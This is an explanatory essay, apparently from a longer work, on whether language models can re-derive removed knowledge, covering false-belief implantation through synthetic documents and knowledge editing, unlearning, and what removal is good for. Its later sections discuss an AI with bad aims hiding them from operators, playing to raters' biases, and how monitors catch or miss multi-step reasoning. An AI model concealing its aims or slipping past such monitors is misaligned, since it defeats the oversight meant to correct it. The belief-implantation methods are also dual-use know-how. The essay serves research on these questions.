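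If talkie fails to predict the helicopter, the most likely explanation is that it's a weak model. Its conversational version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about the past, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal version in *The Einstein Test*. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough, and the AI system would get all the knowledge available before it and nothing later. They concede that preparing such a dataset would be difficult.

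### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Even with the right data and no leaks, a model may not need the theory. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the Sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a small model, with 109 million weights, to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect.

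Next, the researchers trained the model a little further to give the force on a planet at each moment. The model didn't pick this up quickly. It should have if it already used Newton's law, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. They then ran the model's answers for five groups of solar systems through a program that searches for the simplest formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found five different formulas, none of them anything like Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they replaced the model with a simple method that worked from the true positions, velocities and masses, the same program found Newton's law every time.

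Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, with no indication that these numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models must have encountered Newton's law many times in training, but they didn't recognize that it applied here. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, which date from 2025.

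Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the small model's failure partly to its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the model started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It never built an accurate map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

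That produced a Kepler but not yet a Newton. When the model could see 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly from its internal signals, and the force less well. They then let it see only two positions. For short time steps, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With so little history, the model can't fit an ellipse by tracing the curve. It needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. The researchers could now read the force from the model's signals almost perfectly.

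The model that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions because its method was less sensitive to noise, so training for accurate prediction alone did not favor the Newtonian method. Similarly, a model trained on enough timetables could estimate the duration of a new flight from similar routes without representing the Earth as round. GPT-3.5 did locate unnamed cities from their distances, but it had already learned geography.

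This counts against the idea that any capable predictor must end up with the true theory. It's weaker evidence about a model that does science, because a scientist also asks questions the data doesn't cover. For example, estimating a flight's distance from similar routes works badly for an ocean that no airline yet crosses, but a globe still gives the distance. Liu and colleagues also had to know what a force was before they could find it in the signals, and their model didn't write down a law.

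### Familiar theories under unfamiliar names

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of whether a language model can recognise a theoretical advance. For each of five episodes, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Three episodes came from the history of physics, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, and the researchers made up the other two as controls. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names in place, and 48 per cent when the researchers replaced every name and symbol. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

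They conclude that on these episodes the model seemed to be recalling rather than judging. Relativity stayed at 100 per cent throughout, and they attribute this to the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the letters stand for.

The invented episodes weaken that conclusion. The model presumably couldn't have read about them, yet its accuracy on them still fell from 83 to 25 per cent when the names changed. Meaningless names may just make a passage harder to follow. The test used 60 trials in each condition and only one fairly small model, which is too little evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

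### The case that language models cannot make the leap

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a general reason to expect failures like these. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when a program runs on an input. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and will soon master deduction, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces a new theory.

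The main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. There was far too little data to reach the new theory by induction. Deduction couldn't supply its principles either, since they were the theory's premises. In Zahavy's account, Einstein found them by imagining physical situations, such as what a moving observer would feel, and a system trained on text has no such experience. Zahavy expects more from models that can simulate a consistent physical world.

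The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that Zahavy allows for a simpler kind of abduction, choosing the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. Zahavy rules out the leap to a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

The argument rests on one very unusual discovery, and Zahavy offers it as a position, not as an experimental result. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were deriving things that nobody knew. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Many computer scientists had built their work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis,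 the assumption that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of choices. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, so the assumption is false. OpenAI's AI refuted it separately. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that this second refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

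Floyd–Warshall, one of the 20 algorithms in the algorithm study, finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points in about n³ steps. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 failed to reinvent it in more than half of its trials. Researchers had long suspected that no method could bring the exponent of n below 3, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) lowered it to 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

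Zahavy could answer that these are results in mathematics, where the rules are fixed and a proof settles the matter, and that none of them required a new idea of space or time. That's a fair point, but the 3-SAT result wasn't deduced from given premises. Someone has to think of an algorithm before anyone can prove that it works, and in this case the model thought of it. Whether a model could also have produced general relativity from the physics of 1911 remains open, and a much larger vintage model might help to settle it.

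### Small models and an easy fact

The models that failed at rediscovery were small. The ones that couldn't reinvent algorithms after unlearning had 4 and 12 billion weights, talkie has 13 billion, and the model that missed Newton's law had about 100 million. These failures are reasonable evidence that a developer could remove a fact from a small model without it returning. They are very weak evidence about systems that can find an algorithm no computer scientist had found in decades, and the flat-Earth argument is about systems of that kind.

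The roundness of the Earth is also far easier to derive than relativity. Einstein had one small anomaly to work from and had to give up the idea that time is the same for everyone. A model that has lost the belief that the Earth is round still has millions of distances, flight times and star positions, and the mathematics it needs is more than two thousand years old. It doesn't have to invent a new kind of cause, because it still has the concept of a sphere. In Zahavy's terms, this is the ordinary kind of abduction, choosing among known explanations, which language models can already do.

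Familiarity with spheres doesn't always lead people to conclude that the Earth is round. Chinese astronomers of Yixing's time pictured the heavens as a sphere and still took the ground to be flat, but they had never seen another planet through a telescope. A model that keeps its astronomy retains the fact that Mars, Jupiter and all the other planets are round, so it would eventually have to explain why the Earth is the exception.

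## Can a false belief be put in place of a true one, and does it survive reasoning?

Developers could try to supply that explanation themselves by teaching the model that the Earth is flat, along with a story about why the other planets are round, instead of only removing its belief about the Earth's shape. A model that already has an answer may be less likely to infer another, but the new answer has to fit with the astronomy and geography the model retains.

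### Three ways to implant a belief

The easiest way to replace a true belief with a false one is to put the false claim in the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before every conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights.

A direct edit changes a small part of the weights so that the model completes one sentence differently. Researchers call this knowledge editing. A recent method, AlphaEdit, treats one matrix of weights W as a kind of lookup table, which turns a signal k for the subject "France" into a signal that leads to the answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital. To change the answer to "Rome", AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ that satisfies

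(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK₀ ≈ 0

where v is the signal that leads to "Rome" and K₀ holds signals from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the matrix's output on other subjects the same.

Synthetic document finetuning takes more work. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, including the evidence for it and what follows from it. An AI model then writes 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers train the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about 80 dollars per claim.

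Whether the documents agreed with the description and stated the claim plainly mattered more than whether they looked realistic. That may be why O'Brien and colleagues' false biology documents, which were rewritten one at a time, didn't work.

### Why the consequences should change too

Someone who came to believe that Rome was the capital of France should also expect the Tiber to flow through the French capital. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called these further changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark to test for them. The leading editing methods often changed the target fact but not related facts. These methods also did badly on MQuAKE, a benchmark from the same year whose questions require combining several facts.

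AlphaEdit's second condition suggests one cause, since a change that preserves the output on other subjects will also preserve answers that should change with the edit. Another, according to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), is that an edit spreads better to a related fact when the gradients for the two facts are similar, which a logical connection doesn't guarantee. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, including the one in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

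### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues tested whether any of the three methods produces something that behaves like a real belief. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time and usually in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims by how hard they thought each would be to implant.

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The United States never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |
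| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The researchers tested how far a belief spread by setting tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long hot ovens last. A second AI model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Beliefs implanted through prompting or synthetic documents passed this test except on the egregious claims, where the results were weaker. Beliefs implanted with AlphaEdit mostly failed it.

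One transcript shows an implanted falsehood affecting an estimate on a loosely related topic. The false claim was that financial traders unconsciously choose prices in ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with finance. The model trained on synthetic documents estimated 66 million dollars and cited the imaginary research as a reason for the programmes' growth. The prompted model and the directly edited model each estimated about 23 million.

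The variety of the documents was important. When the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, it answered direct questions just as well but used the claim much less in other tasks.

The three methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, and had another AI model argue against the claim over four turns of debate. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed the abortion amendment by 52 to 48, when in fact 59 per cent had rejected it. A model that had the false result only in its prompt went back to the true one when told to examine its beliefs. The model trained on synthetic documents repeated the false result and kept defending it throughout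 the debate.

No method of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, then asked it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to 30 steps or a simulated working day. In one example, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens. Models switched between the true and false claims partway through their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. When they did, they usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones.

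### What the internal signals show

A model might say that cakes bake at 450°F while its internal signals still mark the statement as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those signals in Llama, using 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, and then applied it to the implanted claims. When the claims were implanted by prompting or synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

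A harder test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. The researchers trained the probe on these and on 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, each time holding out one subject for testing. For most claims, the probe distinguished implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but it missed all the false events set after the end of the training data and three of the five set before it.

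The difference the probe detects doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on signals for how normal or unusual something is. It also responded to signals for hypothetical scenarios, which suggests doubt more strongly.

### Why the law of gravity was brittle

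The model that had learned the inverse-cube law stated it, used it to solve physics problems, and even adjusted its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The flat-Earth argument would predict this, because a false law of gravity conflicts with a great deal that the model still knows. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the time T that a planet takes to go round the Sun grows with its distance r as

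T ∝ r^1.5

and if gravity weakens with the cube, as

T ∝ r²

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Its year should last 11.9 Earth years under the true law and 27 under the false one, and any table of the planets gives 11.9. The false law also makes orbits unstable, so a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. Slocum and colleagues saw that it was hard to decide what else would change, such as the length of the Earth's year, and they intended their long descriptions partly to settle such questions.

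The Kansas vote has few connections of this kind. A model that has lost the true result can't calculate it from the laws of nature or from the votes in other states.

Repetition could explain the same pattern, though. The inverse-square law is in every physics textbook, so it appears in the training text far more often than the result of one state's referendum. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most tests, the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well claims were implanted. That probability would be low for a claim that contradicts many other facts, but also for one whose true version appears many times in the training text. The egregious class mixes these two kinds of claim, since one of its nine claims is that New Zealand has a Middle Island, which no law of nature rules out. Separating the explanations would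 require pairs of claims whose true versions are equally common in the training text but differ greatly in how connected they are to other knowledge.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar limit with a belief about behavior. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as helpful to developers who want to find those flaws. They hoped the model could later learn to reward hack without starting to misbehave in other ways, but this didn't work. They concluded that synthetic documents can steer later learning by adding a new association, but do not easily override an existing one.

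### Why plausible falsehoods survived

Reasoning unsurprisingly failed to correct the Kansas result, since the model could reason only from its memory of the news. The technical falsehoods are a better test. Air contains only about two parts of methane per million, so Roman concrete could absorb very little of it. A model with 70 billion weights probably saw that figure many times in training. Yet the subtle claims mostly survived criticism and debate, and the concrete claim was one of the six that longer reasoning failed to shift. A model can evidently hold a false belief along with facts that count against it, and reason at length without connecting them.

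The models rarely gave up an implanted claim, even when the researchers pointed out a fact that contradicted it. They often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and kept to the claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training in reasoning has given models little practice in questioning what they already believe. If so, this resistance to contrary evidence may not last, because a developer who wants a model to do research has good reason to give it that practice.

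This is evidence against the view that reasoning always restores the truth, but it is little help in predicting what would happen to a belief about the Earth's shape. The two egregious claims in the test of longer reasoning were about cake temperature and comments in computer code. The researchers didn't include the inverse-cube law, which is the closest of the 24 to a flat Earth. They also limited the reasoning to 1,200 tokens, because Qwen3 began to repeat itself beyond that. This is less than a thousand words, which leaves little room to work through the orbits of the planets.

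The models were also reasoning without new information. In another test, the researchers made it appear that the model had searched the web and found a detailed account of the truth. Its belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But a search result supporting the falsehood swayed the unaltered model about as strongly, so the model seems to have been deferring to a source more than discovering an error. A flat-Earth model with access to the web would soon find a source saying that the Earth is round.

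### Reasoning from a premise without believing it

A language model can, to some extent, work out the consequences of a physical law without believing it, just as a physics student can work out how planets would move under an inverse-cube law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds with unfamiliar physics. The models received everyday descriptions of what happens in each world and had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work. Each model tried each world five times.

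- In one world, force sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration (F = mv), so a block stops the instant someone stops pulling it. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts.
- Another followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and fire naturally rises. The models again passed 6 of 15.
- In the hardest, called Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1 per cent of its value each second. No attempt passed.

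The score for the F = mv world understates how well the models reasoned, because Zhang also marked correct but badly organised sets of rules as failures. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts, but Zhang failed three of them for poor organisation. Gemini made a more basic mistake in four of its five attempts, bringing back the real law, F = ma, although the descriptions contradicted it.

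In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. For example, after a minute, a pendulum's length and swing time should both have fallen to 55 per cent of their starting values. A model that applied the ordinary formula, in which swing time depends on the square root of the length, would put the swing time at 74 per cent. Similarly, a model told to assume a flat Earth might describe the horizon correctly and then calculate a flight distance on a sphere.

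The models were also poor at catching such slips. In each world, they reported no earlier error when reviewing at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

Nobody had changed these models' weights, so they presumably still believed in ordinary physics. A correct answer in the F = mv world therefore shows only that a model can follow a false premise. Slocum and colleagues tested whether following a false premise differs from believing it by telling an unaltered model to pretend that their false claims were true. It did well on direct questions but dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its beliefs. It was also much less likely to give the false answer when that answer could cause real harm, whereas the model trained on synthetic documents mostly held to the subtle claims and to the false events dated before its training data ended.

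Such tests can't settle the matter completely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an implanted belief may still be role-play, or may appear only in some contexts, and that it is as hard to verify as any other belief a model has. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, whose author repeated some earlier experiments with synthetic documents, argues that measurement is the main problem, because models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs. The model that used the inverse-cube law in one conversation and rejected it in another fits that description.

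### Do stronger models see through it?

Slocum and colleagues tested models with between 1 and 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones held six implanted claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect more capable models to hold false beliefs less firmly. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the largest model took up the false claims best. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same documents, so greater capability can strengthen both the implanted belief and the knowledge that conflicts with it.

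Warnings had little effect. When every training document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false, the model's belief weakened only for the egregious claims. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a published account of the technique before using the technique on it, but this didn't weaken the implanted beliefs at all. Only training the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend reliably prevented a belief from forming.

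A model can sometimes help expose an implanted belief without rejecting it. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, the model often named the false claim, apparently because the documents had presented the claim as surprising.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, on synthetic documents. It measured how strongly the training took hold and what it damaged, but not whether the model came to doubt what it had learned. A model that can find a new algorithm for 3-SAT could surely work out that an inverse-cube law gives the wrong length for Jupiter's year, but these experiments don't show whether it would do so unprompted.

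### What else the training changes

A model can bring up an implanted claim where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues found that a model taught a false story about a drug for motor neurone disease might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag made this much rarer.

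Nutter and colleagues measured broader damage in Qwen3-14B. Developers usually apply synthetic documents to a finished model, after post-training. The researchers compared this with a method they call grafting, in which they train the earlier, pre-trained version on the documents, record the change in its weights and add that change to the finished model:

grafted weights = finished weights + (pre-trained weights after the documents − pre-trained weights before)

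The table gives averages over five false claims, on scales from 0 to 100. General ability combines tests of knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions and using software tools. The next column shows how much more real the model considers real things than made-up ones, and the last shows how decisively it prefers one option to another.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Real versus made-up | Decisiveness |
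|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Trained after post-training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The usual method lowered the model's general ability by 15 points, while grafting lowered it by less than one. The grafted model's weaker belief doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers stopped the usual training early, at a belief score of 84.2, general ability had already fallen to 66.3. In a related experiment that implanted habits of behaviour, the usual method also raised the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1 to 55 per cent.

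Most of this damage seems to come from the training procedure rather than from a conflict between the false claim and the model's other knowledge. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues put a version of Qwen3-14B through their own post-training and then trained it on documents describing an AI's concern for animal welfare. Nothing in that subject contradicts arithmetic, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82 to 3 per cent. A grafted version scored 65 per cent. A model trained on the documents before post-training scored 92 per cent and hardly confused made-up things with real ones.

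A false belief can also harm a model's reasoning on other questions. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, tested the effect of correcting false beliefs in models with about 7 billion weights. They had each model generate the claims behind its wrong answers, then trained it to make the false claims less likely and the true ones more likely. Accuracy on new questions rose by as much as 9.6 points. Training directly on the answers instead lowered one model's accuracy on new questions from 42.9 to 39.6 per cent. Implanting a false belief could therefore be expected to lower accuracy on questions outside the training set.

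Grafting can't prevent that kind of harm. A model that consistently applied an inverse-cube law of gravity would miscalculate the orbit of every planet, and one that consistently assumed the Earth was flat would badly miscalculate the flight from Sydney to Santiago.

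## For which purposes is an imperfect removal enough?

Most people who want to remove something from a model want to remove something other than the shape of the Earth. The kind of removal they need depends on whether the model could work out the missing item again and whether that would matter.

| What someone wants gone | Example | Could the model work it out again? | Is an imperfect removal worth having? |
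|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | A person's phone number | Almost never | Usually |
| Copyrighted text | A chapter of a recent novel | No, though it may describe similar characters | Usually |
| A retracted claim | A drug's benefit in a trial with invented data | Only by a lucky guess, or if the claim is true after all | Yes, though a note of the retraction may be better |
| Knowledge a beginner lacks | How programs handle errors, in a simulated student | Yes, with teaching, which is the aim | Yes |
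| Dangerous technical knowledge | How to make a toxic molecule | Partly | Yes, alongside other safeguards |
| An AI's knowledge of its own situation | Which checks its developers run on it | Few of the details, but much of the general picture | Yes, for a while and with monitoring |
| A basic fact about the world | The Earth is round | Yes, by many routes | Rarely |

### Private data and copyrighted text

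No general principle implies a person's phone number, and a model that guesses ten random digits has one chance in ten billion of being right. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a measure of how much a model depends on a single training example:

memorisation score = P(right answer after training with the example) − P(right answer after training without it)

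A phone number that appears in only one document might score close to 1, but a document that gives the Earth's shape would score close to 0 because thousands of others contain the same fact.

Triantafillou and colleagues also propose separate names for two aims. Untraining cancels the effect of particular examples, while unlearning removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate. Suppose a forget set holds two circles and a star, and the rest of the training data has many circles but hardly any stars. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the circles, because the remaining data has many of them, but it gets the star wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues class privacy requests as untraining and the removal of dangerous behaviour as unlearning.

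Untraining may be enough for a patient who objects only that a company used her medical records without her consent. But untraining won't keep her condition secret if a model can infer it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model someone's address and other public details, which the model combines with patterns it learned from data about similar people. A model could reveal the patient's condition this way without having trained on her records. California's privacy regulators treat such an inference as personal information when it goes into a profile of a consumer.

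*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy the "most viable application" of unlearning, because the data to be removed are specific and identifiable. It also points out that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while existing tests can show only that the data were probably deleted.

The exact text of a novel is also too arbitrary for a model to reconstruct from a general knowledge of English. Characters are harder to remove. Bogen and colleagues write that a developer might have to make a model unlearn other cartoon mice to stop it from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse. But American copyright law protects the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves, and accepts independent creation as a defence. Re-derivation might therefore be lawful where copying isn't, though it would be hard to prove, because other copies or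 imitations of the work may remain in the training data.

### Retracted claims

A model that reasons well shouldn't return to a false claim, because the evidence is against the claim. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, so some retracted claims are true, and nobody should mind if a model reaches a true claim from better evidence.

Models do need some correction, however. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models labelled between 82 and 88 per cent of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They wrongly reported a retraction for only 28 of 34,070 other articles.

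Unlearning can reduce a model's knowledge of retracted claims, but it may also damage its knowledge of sound research. In SciUnlearn, a benchmark of scientific claims, unlearning one set of questions about retracted papers barely affected OLMo's answers to a second set. When Paul and colleagues reversed the experiment and unlearned the second set, OLMo's score on the first fell from 88 to 55 per cent. But its score on papers that the retracted ones cite also fell, from 87 to 68 per cent.

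A model that can state the claim and report that the journal withdrew it may be more useful to a scientist than one without the claim. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that testers could mistake a correct historical answer for a failed removal. A model that checks an up-to-date online list of retractions may not need to unlearn retracted claims.

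### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge can't control what a model does if a user can put the knowledge back. They give the example of a model that knows some simple features of animals, which they call axioms, and some concepts built from them, which they call theorems. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model must still know "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about tigers again:

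original model's answer to a question ≈ unlearned model's answer to (definition + question)

This would work even on a model retrained without any mention of tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter what goes into the model and what comes out, though they expect filters to be imperfect. An attacker can even learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples, report no experiments, and explicitly exclude privacy from their argument.

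Privacy is different because a user who types in a phone number already knows it. The argument is stronger when the model adds something to what the user supplies. Bogen and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *UnUnlearning*, imagine someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand it. Even after the recipe is removed from a model, the model might still explain it. Similarly, a user who pastes in measurements of noon shadows need not know the Earth's shape.

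Later work has turned this argument into a test. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds passages or example questions to the prompt and checks whether unlearned biology and cybersecurity knowledge comes back. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cautions that prompts and further training can both give a model new information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived. Whether it survived matters to an auditor who wants to know if a company deleted someone's data, but much less to a developer who wants a belief to stay gone, because the model has the belief again in either case.

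For some purposes, a model should still use unlearned information when the prompt supplies it. A doctor who pastes a patient's records into the prompt wants the hospital's model to read them, even if it has unlearned them. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that ordinary unlearning can prevent this. In one case, a small Gemma model failed to give the right answer even though the answer was in its prompt. The paper proposes adding a loss term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's when the prompt contains the relevant passage. This restored the model's use of the passage without weakening the forgetting.

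*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses unlearning to create models that play beginners for students to teach. An irreversible removal would be useless for this purpose, because the models must be able to relearn what they lost. The researchers made the models unlearn between 10 and 50 per cent of the target knowledge and then taught it to them again. The models recovered much of it, though less completely when they had unlearned more.

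### Dangerous technical knowledge

Barez and colleagues think unlearning is much less promising for dangerous abilities than for private data, because an ability can emerge from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. A model that has lost a method of attacking software might rebuild it from basic programming. One that has lost a way of making a toxic substance might find another, which could be harder to detect. They don't test either possibility. They also warn that removal could leave blind spots, since a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

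How much of this knowledge would stay gone depends on where it came from. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, puts virology among the subjects that are very hard to rediscover from scratch. But a model with enough time to think could probably rediscover known types of software vulnerability. This division is plausible because much of virology comes from experiments whose results nobody could have predicted by reasoning alone, while a model can read a program and test its ideas on a computer. Since Roger wrote, a model has found a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, so models probably now need less thinking time to rediscover these vulnerabilities.

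Roger also suggests that developers could remove skills by removing the facts they depend on. For example, a model can't write Python without knowing the syntax. But talkie's few simple programs suggest that examples in a prompt can restore at least a little of such a skill.

### What an AI knows about its own situation

Developers might also want an AI to know less about itself. Barez and colleagues note that an AI with bad aims could exploit what it knows about its training, for example by playing to the known biases of the people who score its answers. Removing this knowledge might prevent such behaviour. It could also let researchers test how the AI acts when it knows less about its circumstances.

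An AI cannot work out from general knowledge who runs the laboratory or which security measures protect its computers, so Roger counts most facts of this kind as very hard to rediscover. An AI that works inside the laboratory may still come across them in emails and code.

General strategy is much easier to work out. An AI that has aims and knows its operators could change them needs only a few steps of reasoning to see that hiding those aims might help. Soares worries about a similar case. Roger accepts that an AI could probably rediscover such ideas with enough thought, but would still remove them from any AI that doesn't need them for safety research, provided someone monitors its written reasoning.

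### Making re-derivation slower and easier to notice

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the distillation experiments, similarly argues that an AI wanting to interfere with safety research would do less damage if it didn't know where researchers discuss their work or what their tests look like. It would have to reason at greater length to work these things out, which would give its operators a better chance of noticing.

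Suppose that a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each suspicious step. If the AI recalls the fact in a single step, the monitor catches it one time in ten. If the AI needs 20 steps, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent and that the AI writes every step down, and neither is guaranteed. A monitor that doesn't recognise shadow measurements as a clue to the Earth's shape may miss all 20 steps for the same reason. Models can reach some conclusions without writing anything down, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed cities. The essay makes the argument conditional on models continuing to reason in ordinary language.

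Re-deriving a fact also doesn't by itself change the model's weights, so a model without a memory would have to work out the Earth's shape again in each conversation. That takes time and gives the monitor another chance to catch it. This protection disappears if the model can save notes, or if its developers later train it on its own transcripts.

The essay's author is less hopeful, and suspects that no removal method that uses little computing can withstand a determined attacker, because a network uses the same weights for many abilities. Lee and colleagues' full distillation procedure needs most of the computing that retraining would. Suppression that uses little computing may still be enough against ordinary users who can't alter the weights.

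Roger agrees with Soares about the most capable systems. Removal can't stop a model from rediscovering information or learning it again from a prompt, and Roger expects both problems to grow as models improve. His case depends on there being a period when AI systems are already dangerous but still can't easily regain the removed knowledge. Removing knowledge of virology could be valuable during that period, but the Earth's shape would still be a poor candidate for removal because it is so easy to work out.

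### Limits on outputs, tools and data

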